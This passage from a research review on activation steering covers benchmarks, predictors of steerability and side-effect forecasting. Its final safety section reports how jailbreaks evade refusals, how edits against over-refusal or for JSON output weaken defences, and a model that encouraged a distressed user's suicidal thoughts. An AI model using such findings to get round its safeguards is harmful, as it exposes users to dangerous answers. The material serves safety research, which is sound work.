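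A third test by Herbster and colleagues is the clearest warning that a fixed edit can correct one behavior and make ordinary answers worse. The instructions told Llama to insult people. At a strength of 3, the fixed edit raised the score for non-toxicity from 19.6 to 85.0, close to the 89.2 that Llama reached under good instructions. Coherence was 90.5. On AlpacaEval's ordinary requests, however, a fixed edit of the same strength won only 6% of comparisons with the unedited model, and even at a strength of 1 it won only 37%. The mirror edit won 49% to 53% over its whole range.

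The judge's scores and the win rates come from different prompts and slightly different layers (26 and 29), so the same answers didn't pass one test and fail the other. Someone who tested only on prompts inviting abuse would see a polite, fluent model and miss the damage to its answers on other prompts.

Pairwise judging doesn't automatically solve the problem. Herbster and colleagues also had the judge pick the better of two answers, which ranked the strengths in much the same order as its scores had. But they used the same judge model and told it to consider the target trait along with coherence. A pairwise test of quality should not ask the judge to consider the trait.

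A single score can miss problems that appear in long answers and long conversations. When the fixed edit used the compassion vector at strengths of 4 and above, Llama's answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. At a strength of only 2, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% over ten turns with a distressed user. Only the mirror edit kept this repetition stable.

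### Keeping a story realistic

Following an instruction inside a story is harder than adopting a mood, because the right response depends on what the user tries next. *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FreeInstruct, a benchmark of 1,212 short stories that must stay realistic. In each one, the user tries to add something impossible, such as a detective solving a murder through precognition. A good continuation gives the story a plausible turn, without accepting the impossible event or refusing to continue.

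Their method, Concise-SAE, edits SAE features:

1. Have a model rewrite stories so that one version follows the instruction and another breaks it.
2. Add a keyword, such as "realistic", to the end of each version and record the activation there.
3. Find the 15 features that are most often active for stories that follow the instruction but not for those that break it, and the 15 with the opposite pattern.
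4. Search for 30 strengths, one per feature, that maximise compliance − needless refusal + quality. The model being edited supplies all three scores.

The features for following the instruction were nearly perpendicular to those for breaking it, so subtracting one group isn't the same as adding the other. On Llama 3.1 8B, editing either group alone gave 77% to 79% compliance, and editing both gave 86%.

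GPT-4o judged the final answers. The table gives the percentage that stayed realistic, and a quality score from 0 to 1.

| Model | Unedited | Examples in prompt | Best earlier edit | Concise-SAE | Quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0 | 62.7 | 78.7 | 86.0 | 0.910 → 0.932 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.7 | 61.3 | 70.0 | 88.7 | 0.912 → 0.947 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.7 | 18.7 | 22.7 | 53.3 | 0.902 → 0.857 |

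The gains in compliance are large, even compared with worked examples in the prompt. The comparison with a plain instruction is less clear. Zhao and colleagues list direct prompting among their baselines, but the results have no row with that name, so the unedited model's prompt may or may not have included the requirement that the story be realistic.

The quality scores are weak evidence of better writing. Half of each score measures language, and the other half measures whether the answer follows the user's request and stays realistic, so the total can rise because of compliance alone. The method also has an optional step in which the model rewrites its first answer to make it more fluent, so some of the improvement could come from rewriting rather than from the edit.

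The keyword matters less than Zhao and colleagues claim. They report that performance collapses with an irrelevant word such as "banana", but Llama still reached 84% compliance with an irrelevant keyword. Compliance fell by 10 points on the larger Gemma and 21 on the smaller one. Tuning the strengths helped on all three models, most of all on the smallest, where it raised compliance from 21% with a simple fixed edit to 53%. Excessive strength caused the usual repetition, with the model writing "key" over and over when asked for a secret key.

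The method requires an SAE trained for the model. It also requires a new search for each instruction, which makes it a poor fit for instructions that change with every request.

### Whether an edit makes writing better

Few studies have asked human readers whether activation editing improves a model's writing. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its main method strengthens selected weights, but the paper compares that method with a CAA vector on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

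The CAA vector contrasts the models' highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers on a test of naming ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The score is 100 times the average of 1 − cos(a, b) over all pairs of the first seven valid words, where a and b are the standard word vectors for each pair. On the same test, the edited models averaged the 94th percentile of human scores, while prompting reached the 88th. A vector built only from creative and uncreative prompts did no better than prompting.

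720 people rated answers to two more open-ended tasks, inventing uses for everyday objects and designing a game-show challenge. Each person saw five unedited and five edited answers without labels. The activation edit's advantage did not reliably carry over to either task. The weight edit made answers more original and surprising, but the suggested uses for objects became less useful.

The activation edit did make answers more varied. The similarity between a model's own suggested uses fell by 6.6%, more than with the weight edit. So measuring variety is a poor substitute for asking readers. Better creativity vectors may still be possible. This one came from lists of words, and a vector built from highly rated stories might transfer better. According to Schapiro and colleagues, an earlier study reported more creative writing from an activation edit, but with one model, one task and one human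 judge.

Models have room to improve at creative writing. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), readers found the human story more creative than the model's in 88 of 100 pairs. Suitable tests for edited models already exist. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) has readers compare two anonymous answers, once for following the constraints and once for overall quality. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which ten creative writers applied 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories. More researchers need to run such tests on activation edits before gains in writing quality are as well established as style control.

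### Reading one edited answer

One sample story from Zhao and colleagues shows what to check. Jean has had a job interview, and the company has promised to call the next day. The user adds that a crow flew into her window and left a note saying she was hired. In the edited continuation, Jean wonders who wrote the note and decides to wait for the call. The company calls the next day with an offer, which she accepts. She keeps the note as a memento but resolves not to let it influence her decision.

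- Style: the target was realism, and nothing impossible happens. The story dismisses the note as a coincidence. This passes.
- Relevance: the continuation uses the note but drops the crow. Jean even wonders how the note reached her window, which the user had already explained.
- Repetition: no phrase loops, but the story mentions the company's call and then Jean's relief that the company called. A longer answer would need a count of repeated phrases.
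- Factual content: the call comes when the story said it would. The ending fails, because Jean has already accepted the job when she resolves not to let the note affect her decision.

A judge scoring only realism would give this answer full marks. To find out whether the edit improved the story, a reader should compare the edited and unedited continuations without knowing which is which. For an answer about the real world, the reader should also check each factual claim in both versions, because the unedited model makes mistakes too.

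## Which behaviours respond, and what predicts it

The emotion vectors in the previous section worked for disgust and fear but not for surprise. If experimenters could predict such failures, they could skip the search over layers and strengths for behaviours that will never respond. Several studies have therefore applied the same editing method to dozens of behaviours, and some look for measurements that predict the outcome before any editing.

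### Fifty behaviours in one model

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared editing with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The study also circulates as *What Can We Actually Steer?*, the title used earlier for its coherence scores. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it or are neutral, paired every prompt with 20 questions, and computed the difference in means at layer 15. The prompting baseline told the model who to be. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it showed the behaviour, and separately for relevance and coherence.

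| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Edited | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned traits | Manipulation, power seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Style cues gave mixed results. Edits produced double spacing well but often did worse than the baseline at capital letters.

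Editing's leads were two or three points, but mean relevance fell to 44.0, against roughly 80 for prompting. Many edited answers therefore showed a trait such as extraversion but ignored the question.

Bas and Novak conclude that edits can bring out a model's dispositions but not its knowledge. A disposition affects everything a model writes, so a constant vector can produce it. Impersonating Marie Curie requires particular facts, such as the discovery of radium, at particular points in the answer. This agrees with the earlier argument that a constant vector cannot hold the content of any one answer. Llama clearly has the facts, since it scored 89.1 when prompted, but the vector seems unable to elicit them.

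Other parts of the study fit the explanation less well. Writing in capital letters requires no knowledge, and edits in RealControlBench did well on a very similar rule, all-lowercase answers. The ranking also changes in the study's sweep over strengths, where persona archetypes and style cues peaked highest, while personality and misaligned traits peaked lower and faded sooner. The paper doesn't explain why this ranking differs from the averages in the table. Public figures did worst in both analyses, so that result is the safest to rely on.

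The scores for misaligned traits also call for caution. Safety training teaches a model to resist requests to manipulate people, so prompting may be an unusually weak baseline here. The largest gain was for hallucination, where editing beat prompting by more than 60 points. But an edit that is too strong makes almost any answer ramble and include invented details, which a judge could easily score as hallucination. A random-vector control would help rule this out.

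### Broad aims and exact wording

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts behaviours by how exactly they specify the text. Its benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 targets concerning personality, sentiment and features of language. A third are broad aims, such as expressing autonomy. Another third specify a manner, such as expressing autonomy by describing one's own choices. The rest require exact wording, such as "self-authored", "hooray" or "(i.e.,".

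GPT-4.1 mini scores each answer from 0 to 4 on the target, on following the user's instruction and on fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, as in AxBench. The table averages the published scores over the three subject areas. The learned vector comes from RePS, a method that trains on pairs of answers with and without the target.

| Model and method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
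|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, plain prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B, difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, learned vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, plain prompt | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, difference in means | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, learned vector | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain prompt | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, difference in means | 2.68 | 2.83 | 0.16 |
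| Llama 3.1 8B, learned vector | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 |

For broad aims, the edits scored about as well as a plain prompt. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its score to 3.1 on Qwen and 3.3 on Llama, again higher than the edits.

In Xu and colleagues' tests on Qwen and Llama, the difference in means did at least as well on manner as on broad aims, but failed almost completely on exact wording. Control therefore seems to drop suddenly at exact wording, although they describe it as getting worse with each step towards detail. The failure resembles the one with the fixed ending "Hope this helps!" in RealControlBench. The learned vector did better, presumably because training can encode a preference for a particular word in it.

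The subject of the target mattered much less. Averaged over all models and levels, the learned vector scored about 2.5 on personality and between 2.2 and 2.3 on both sentiment and language features. How precisely a target dictates the wording may therefore matter more than whether it is a disposition or a style. This would also help explain the results for public figures, since a convincing imitation of Marie Curie depends on many specific words, but it doesn't explain the trouble with capital letters.

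SteerEval cannot fully separate the effect of a target's exactness from the effect of its rarity. The unedited models scored between 0.8 and 1.2 on broad aims but below 0.1 on exact wording, because almost nobody writes words like "self-authored" unprompted. Edits may fail on exact wording because the model rarely produces it, rather than because it is exact. Testing an exact but common word, such as "however", would help distinguish these explanations.

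### Inputs that move the wrong way

Even when a behaviour responds on average, it may shift in the opposite direction on some inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* by measuring the effect of CAA on each question separately. They tested Llama 2 7B chat and Qwen 1.5 14B chat on 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's opinions, personality or attitude to risk.

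Their measure starts from logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. For each question, the margin is

m = logit of the wanted answer − logit of the other answer.

A question's steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to m at seven edit strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. If the slope is negative, a stronger edit makes the wanted answer less likely, and the question is called an anti-steerable input.

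An average can hide many inputs on which an edit works against its purpose. If an edit raises the margin by 2 on seven questions and lowers it by 1 on the other three, the average change is +1.1, even though the edit backfired on 30% of the questions.

In several of the 40 datasets, close to 50% of inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering moved them the wrong way. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested 36 similar datasets on the same Llama model. They built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

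A vector unrelated to the behaviour should lower the margin about as often as it raises it, giving a share of roughly 50%. Behaviours with shares near 50% may therefore respond poorly because the vector does not represent them, rather than because they are hard to steer.

The share of inputs that move the wrong way is also a limited measure of harm, because it counts small and large movements equally and a backward movement need not change the model's answer. If a third of inputs move the wrong way, fewer than a third of the answers may have got worse. Papers should also report how far those inputs moved and how many answers flipped.

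Tan and colleagues traced part of the problem to the position of the answers. Although they had balanced "A" with "B" and "Yes" with "No" in the training examples, the edits worked better for one option than the other, and the favoured option varied by dataset. Suppose an edit adds 0.5 to the margin of the wanted answer and also adds 1 to the logit of "B". The margin then rises by 1.5 when "B" is the wanted answer and falls by 0.5 when "A" is. The average is still +0.5, but half the inputs are anti-steerable. A similar slot effect complicated the multiple-choice results for commonsense. It accounts for much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remains unexplained.

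Changing the layer or the format of the training prompts seems unlikely to fix poor steerability. Tan and colleagues searched again for the best layer on the least steerable datasets, and for almost all of them it was the same layer as before. Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The resulting vectors could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but none of the seven clearly outperformed the others.

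Steerability seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. When datasets were ranked by steerability, the rankings for Llama and Qwen had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If steering fails on a dataset in one model, it is therefore more likely to fail on that dataset in another, although the same behaviour might respond with different questions.

Vectors also mostly kept working when Tan and colleagues added an instruction for or against the behaviour to the prompt. The rank correlation between steerability with and without the added text was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer worse where the added text had changed the unedited model's behaviour more, though this relationship was weak. This is a drawback because people usually want an edit for something the model does not already do.

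### Checking the examples before editing

Building a vector already requires activations from examples with and without the behaviour. Braun and colleagues show that two simple calculations on those activations help predict how well the vector will work.

*Agreement* measures whether the examples point the same way. If dᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i, and v is the average of these differences, then

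agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, v).

It is near 1 when all pairs have nearly the same difference and near 0 when the differences scatter. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* uses a related quantity to choose a layer.

*Separation* measures whether the two groups overlap. Project every activation onto the line through the two group averages, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the averages on that line and σ the typical spread within a group. Then

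d′ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ.

If two groups have bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, about 2% of each group falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between their means when d′ is 4, and 31% when d′ is 1.

Datasets with high agreement or high separation had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. The two measures correlate with each other, so high values on both are not much stronger evidence than a high value on one. Both results come from one model, one editing method and multiple-choice questions, and they don't give a cutoff below which editing won't work. A sensible use of the measures is to compare a new behaviour with one known to respond in the same model. A couple of hundred examples should be enough, since vectors built from different samples of that size were almost identical, while those from samples of 5 to 30 were very different.

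Low agreement has more than one possible cause. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) attributes unreliable edits to behaviours that no single straight direction represents well. Tan and colleagues raise the possibility that a dataset combines several behaviours that the model represents separately. In that case, splitting the examples and building a vector for each group might work.

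### Why a bigger difference predicted nothing

In Bas and Novak's tests on 50 behaviours, edits did not work noticeably better when the two groups of activations were further apart. The correlation between the size of the difference and the average trait score was −0.045 (p = 0.76).

A toy example shows how size can mislead. Each behaviour below has two training pairs.

| Behaviour | Differences | Average difference | Length | Agreement |
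|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |
| B | (12, 0) and (−4, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 |

B's vector is longer than A's, but it points the wrong way for one of B's two pairs, while A's points the right way for both. A vector's length doesn't measure how much the differences vary from pair to pair.

The search over strengths makes a vector's length even less informative, because a longer vector reaches its best result at a lower α. Some of the length may also come from incidental differences between the prompts, such as topic or wording.

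The study's data on sample size support the same conclusion. As the number of examples grew, the average difference shrank, but the vectors improved. With 100 or more examples, Bas and Novak could use higher strengths before coherence collapsed than with ten. Averaging more examples removes noise, and noise makes a vector longer without making it more useful.

However, it isn't entirely clear what they measured, because they describe the separation in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between the examples' trait scores. If it was the trait scores, the result shows only that examples with a larger difference in scores don't make better vectors. Either way, it doesn't contradict Braun and colleagues, whose measures take the variation between examples into account.

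### Reading the answer at an intermediate layer

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a measure for targets that consist of a single token. It uses the logit lens, a technique that takes an activation partway through the model and converts it into next-token probabilities as if no layers remained. For a set of prompts with known answers, the measure at layer ℓ is

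A_lin(ℓ) = share of prompts whose correct answer is the most probable token at layer ℓ.

If 30 of 40 prompts already give the right answer at layer 20, then A_lin(20) = 0.75. Calculating this requires no training or editing.

Billa tested it on 24 matched sets of prompts, each with two possible answers and about 22 prompts per answer. The edit was the difference in means between prompts with the target answer and the rest, and its effect was the increase in the target's probability on the other prompts. In five models, the highest A_lin at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect. For continents, for example, A_lin peaked at about 0.7, and editing raised the target's probability by 77 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts involving odd and even numbers, A_lin mostly peaked below 0.05, and editing typically raised the probability by less than one percentage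 point.

This is probably because the model converts an edited activation into probabilities the same way it converts any other. If applying that conversion to the vector alone favours the target word, adding the vector should make the word more probable. A high A_lin suggests that the model already represents the concept in a form the conversion can use.

Outside these matched sets, on five more varied families including arithmetic, geography and analogies, the correlation was only 0.18, which is not statistically significant. Billa attributes this to differences in format and number of answers, which is reasonable, but someone choosing between real tasks faces the same differences. Many concepts also have both an A_lin and an effect near zero, which raises the original correlation. Among concepts with a peak above 0.1, that correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, though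 it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.

One individual failure was gender, where editing added only 1.2 points even though A_lin reached 0.50. Billa attributes this to the target word "she" already having a probability of about 40%, which left little room to improve. But that still left 60 points, so something else must have limited the edit.

Within a single concept, the measure is useful for choosing a layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the layer with the highest A_lin gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of the five varied families, but only 0.1% for geography. A trained classifier was no substitute, because it told the answers apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where editing did nothing.

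These results raise a doubt about the dispositions-and-knowledge explanation. Billa tried to turn answers about London into answers about Paris. In Gemma 2 2B, editing the middle layer had no effect, but editing layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris". In Llama 3.1 8B, A_lin for all five varied families peaked between layers 25 and 31. Bas and Novak edited layer 15 of that model, which may suit personality but be too early for facts. Still, changing one place name is far easier than sustaining an impersonation, so editing a later layer might not make the model impersonate Marie Curie successfully. Testing the same 50 behaviours at every layer would largely show whether the choice of layer explains the difference.

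| Predictor | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the average difference | Correlation of −0.045 over 50 behaviours | Ignores variation between examples |
| Agreement | Predicted effect and reliability on 36 datasets | One model, multiple choice only |
| Separation, d′ | The same 36 datasets | Largely repeats agreement |
| Peak A_lin | Rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 on 24 matched sets | Single-token answers; 0.18 on varied tasks |

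Billa suggests not using a difference in means if the peak A_lin is below 0.05, and using one if it is above 0.1. For behaviours that take whole sentences to express, agreement and separation are better measures, followed by a small trial that counts the inputs that move the wrong way. None of these measures predicts whether an edit will work better than a prompt.

### Forecasting the side effects

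An edit that changes its target behaviour may also change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, August 2026) measured this coupling for 67 behaviours, including initiative, thoroughness, empathy and the use of analogies, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

1. Build a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour and add it to every token at one layer near the middle.
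2. Find the widest range of strengths over which the text stays readable.
3. At five strengths across that range, generate four answers to each of 96 prompts. The prompts cover six situations, such as fixing code, comforting an upset user and writing fiction.
4. Have a judge model, Gemma 4 31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviours. Most of the scales run from 1 to 4.
5. For each pair of behaviours, fit a line showing how the score for one changes with the strength of the edit for the other. Average the slopes over the prompts and multiply by the width of the range.

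The result is the total change in one behaviour as the edit for another increases from its lowest usable strength to its highest. Only vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour counted as edits, and each model had between 47 and 52 of them.

Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 per edit. The typical side effect changed a score by 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma 3 4B was a 1.09-point rise in initiative from an edit for explaining policies clearly. In a small control, random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points.

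Many of these effects share one pattern, which accounts for about 64% of the variation. Edits tend to make answers either more elaborate, with more explanation, examples and initiative, or more terse. Answer length alone explains at most 19% of the coupling between effects.

People often check for side effects by measuring the cosine similarity between two vectors. The similarity explained 6% of the variation in coupling in Gemma 3 4B, 1% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Qwen. The best of several corrected versions reached 23%, but the best version differed between models, and picking it required measuring the side effects first.

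One reason is that similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't capture coupling that differs by direction. In Gemma 3 4B, an edit for thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while an edit for admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a significant effect in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26%.

Most such pairs did agree in sign, so this asymmetry can't be the whole explanation. Some behaviours also shift more easily than others. The behaviour being scored accounted for 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of the effects, compared with 5% to 15% for the behaviour being edited. Cosine similarity doesn't reflect this sensitivity or what the later layers do to the vector. The formula α(v·w), given earlier for an unwanted change, applies only at the edited layer.

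Ong and colleagues take the later layers into account with two tools trained on 1,300 to 2,000 unedited answers per model. One is a matrix W that predicts the activation four or five layers after the edit from the activation at the edited layer. The other is a set of linear probes. Each probe rⱼ estimates the judge's score for behaviour j from the later activation. The forecast for an edit v is

predicted effect on behaviour j = rⱼ · (Wv).

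Suppose v = (1, 0), the later layers turn it into Wv = (0.5, 1), and the probe for empathy is r = (0, 0.8). The forecast is the dot product of Wv and r, which is 0.8, so it predicts more empathy. Comparing v directly with r would suggest no side effect, because their dot product is zero.

The table shows how well several methods ranked the side effects of an edit they had not seen, as average rank correlations.

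| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Similarity, corrected for shared directions | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Forecast from W and the probes | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Side effects copied from the most similar measured edit | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast predicts side effects clearly better than similarity does, but it falls far below the ceiling, so the paper's description of them as "largely predictable" is generous. The forecast is better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it gave the right sign in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Ranking behaviours by how much they had moved under other edits identified the largest effects more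 accurately than the forecast did.

That ranking and copying from a similar edit both require earlier measurements. Someone who has already tested several edits on a model should therefore reuse those results before training probes. For a first edit, the forecast can suggest which side effects to test first, but it can't replace the tests because roughly a quarter of its signs are wrong.

Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues ran the edits and gave the probes the true change in activations instead of the change predicted from W, the correlations barely changed in two models and rose from 0.39 to 0.45 in the third. The probes learn from the judge's scores, which may contribute to the error. A second judge model ranked answers similarly (correlation 0.93), but one researcher's ratings met the agreement threshold on only four of the 15 behaviours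 checked.

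## Safety: intended gains and unintended losses

Side effects matter most when they weaken a safeguard. Safety training teaches instruction-tuned models to refuse harmful requests, and an edit can make those refusals more or less reliable. Researchers have had some success with edits that make models more truthful and harder to misuse, but have also found that edits with harmless aims, such as producing well-formatted data, can make a model answer requests it used to refuse.

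### Edits meant to make a model safer

Inference-Time Intervention, the 2023 method that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, was an early attempt to make a model more truthful by editing its activations. Its gain in the later comparison with FLORAIN was modest, and the score covered only truthfulness, which the edit was meant to improve.

Few researchers checked what such edits did to other safeguards. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, list the side-effect checks behind twelve editing methods and benchmarks. Five, including Inference-Time Intervention, had only a check that the text stayed coherent, three had a check of ability on benchmarks, and four had neither. None had a test of whether safeguards held up under attack.

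*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared activation edits with prompts on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Safety prompts tended to reduce unsafe answers, but they could make a model less truthful, more biased and more likely to refuse harmless requests. Activation edits worked better for truthfulness and bias, but often made the model less useful in general. The better choice therefore depends on the kind of safety needed. A higher safety score can also be misleading. On RealControlBench, for example, edits mostly corrected a tendency to call every command unsafe.

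### Capping the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues' activation capping (January 2026) targets persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards by giving the model a character to play. The edit uses the Assistant Axis, the direction described earlier that separates a model's default manner from its other characters. Unlike adding a vector, capping leaves an activation unchanged if it is already far enough towards the default manner.

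Capping resembles the target edit that Herbster and colleagues tested for honesty, which moves every token below a boundary to a single value. But capping moves tokens only as far as the boundary, so a token just below it barely shifts. This may explain why capping does less damage than the target edit did. Lu and colleagues' threshold is close to the average for default answers, though, so many tokens in ordinary answers must fall below it and shift slightly.

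To test the method, Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 combinations of a jailbreak and a harmful question. Their three unedited models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time with a jailbreak and 0.5% to 4.5% of the time without one. A judge model labelled the answers, and its labels matched a human reader's on 92% of a sample of 200.

In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping cut the rate of harmful answers to jailbreaks by nearly 60% in relative terms. The rate started at 65% to 89%, so a cut of that size would leave it at 26% to 35%, still far higher than without a jailbreak.

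Lu and colleagues also looked for lost ability on four benchmarks:

- IFEval, with 541 problems on following instructions
- MMLU-Pro, with a sample of 1,400 exam questions
- GSM8K, with a sample of 1,000 school maths problems
- EQ-Bench, with 171 problems on emotional intelligence, which they suspected that capping might weaken

They report that capping did not harm performance and that some settings slightly improved it on some tests. However, they chose the setting by adding up the percentage changes on all four benchmarks, so a 3% rise on GSM8K would cancel out a 3% fall on EQ-Bench. They also compared many layer ranges and four thresholds on the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they used for the final results, so they may somewhat overstate both the safety gain and how well capping preserves ability. Testing the chosen setting, unchanged, on new prompts would give a fairer estimate.

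The method may also help when nobody is attacking the model. In simulated conversations, models stayed near their default manner when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's nature. In one such conversation, Llama encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

A model's distance from its default manner only roughly predicts whether it will give harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues gave models a role and then asked a harmful question, the position on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, but models gave more harmful answers as the demon. Capping treats both roles alike, so it also restrains harmless role play.

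### Fewer needless refusals, weaker defences

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé used edits to reduce this over-refusal in four instruction-tuned models. They then measured three kinds of specificity, meaning how well an edit leaves other things unchanged:

- *General specificity*: the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities, which they tested with MMLU and GSM8K.
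- *Control specificity*: the model keeps closely related behaviour. Here, it should still refuse requests that really are harmful.
- *Robustness specificity*: the related behaviour also survives unfamiliar conditions. Here, the model should still refuse harmful requests that come with a jailbreak.

The table shows how a difference-in-means edit affected each model. The last two columns give the share of answers that a classifier judged safe.

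| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe answers to harmful requests | Safe answers under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Goyal and Daumé tested five editing methods on each model, and safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 5 to 30 percentage points. The 35% to 55% fall they report for Llama 3.1 8B is relative to its unedited score of 55%. Most of these edits would have passed the usual checks, which don't include jailbreaks. Without jailbreaks, safety changed by between −10 and +5 points. MMLU and GSM8K scores mostly changed little, although one learned vector cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%.

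The losses came despite precautions. The examples used to build each edit included refusals of harmful requests, and Goyal and Daumé chose strengths that increased answers to harmless requests without increasing answers to harmful ones. One method also used a vector perpendicular to a direction for genuine refusals, but it still lost 9 to 25 points under jailbreaks.

Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreaks make harmful requests look harmless inside the model. In a plot of Qwen's activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than similar harmful requests without one did. If so, an edit that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking requests would also affect jailbroken ones. The plot shows only two dimensions of one layer in one model, so it supports but does not establish this explanation.

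They also argue that the edits with the largest gains tend to weaken the defences most. That pattern is less clear across models. Llama 3.2 3B gained 16 to 32 points on harmless requests and lost 8 to 15 under jailbreaks, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 4 to 10 and lost 19 to 30. The two models started from different levels, so comparing them at equal effect would help. A prompting baseline would also help, because telling a model to be less cautious might weaken its defences just as much.

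An edit for faithfulness showed the same pattern. It made models rely on a supplied text when the text contradicted what they had learned. The edited models could still answer from memory when given no text, but irrelevant or misleading text led them to make mistakes more often than before.

### Safety losses from compliance and JSON edits

In those experiments, the edits mostly preserved refusals of direct harmful requests. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that edits don't always preserve these refusals. The paper uses "steering externalities" to mean safety losses caused by edits that a developer makes for harmless reasons. It tested two edits, both based only on benign examples. One made models more compliant with ordinary requests, and the other made them answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data.

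The gains were sometimes tiny compared with the losses. In Llama 3 8B, the compliance edit reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2 of 100 to none, but it raised harmful answers to direct harmful requests from 8 of 400 (2%) to 154 (38.5%). In Llama 2 7B, the JSON edit raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, which might be useful. It also raised harmful answers from zero to 11.5%, although the JSON format has no obvious connection with safety.

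Both edits also made automated jailbreaks more effective. One attack that adapts its requests to the model's answers succeeded 77% of the time against unedited Llama 2 7B, 89% after the JSON edit and 95% after the compliance edit. The JSON edit added two successes out of 50 with a second attack and three out of 50 with a third, effects too small to measure well.

Xiong and colleagues offer an explanation based on how an answer begins. The probability of a whole answer is

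P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening).

Safety training may mainly affect how a response opens. Once a model has started to refuse or comply, it usually continues. Suppose, hypothetically, that an unedited model opens with a refusal for 98% of harmful requests and always continues as it began. An edit that lowers that share to 62% would raise harmful answers from 2% to 38%, even if it had no effect after the opening. This could also explain the JSON result, because an answer that opens as structured data doesn't open with a refusal.

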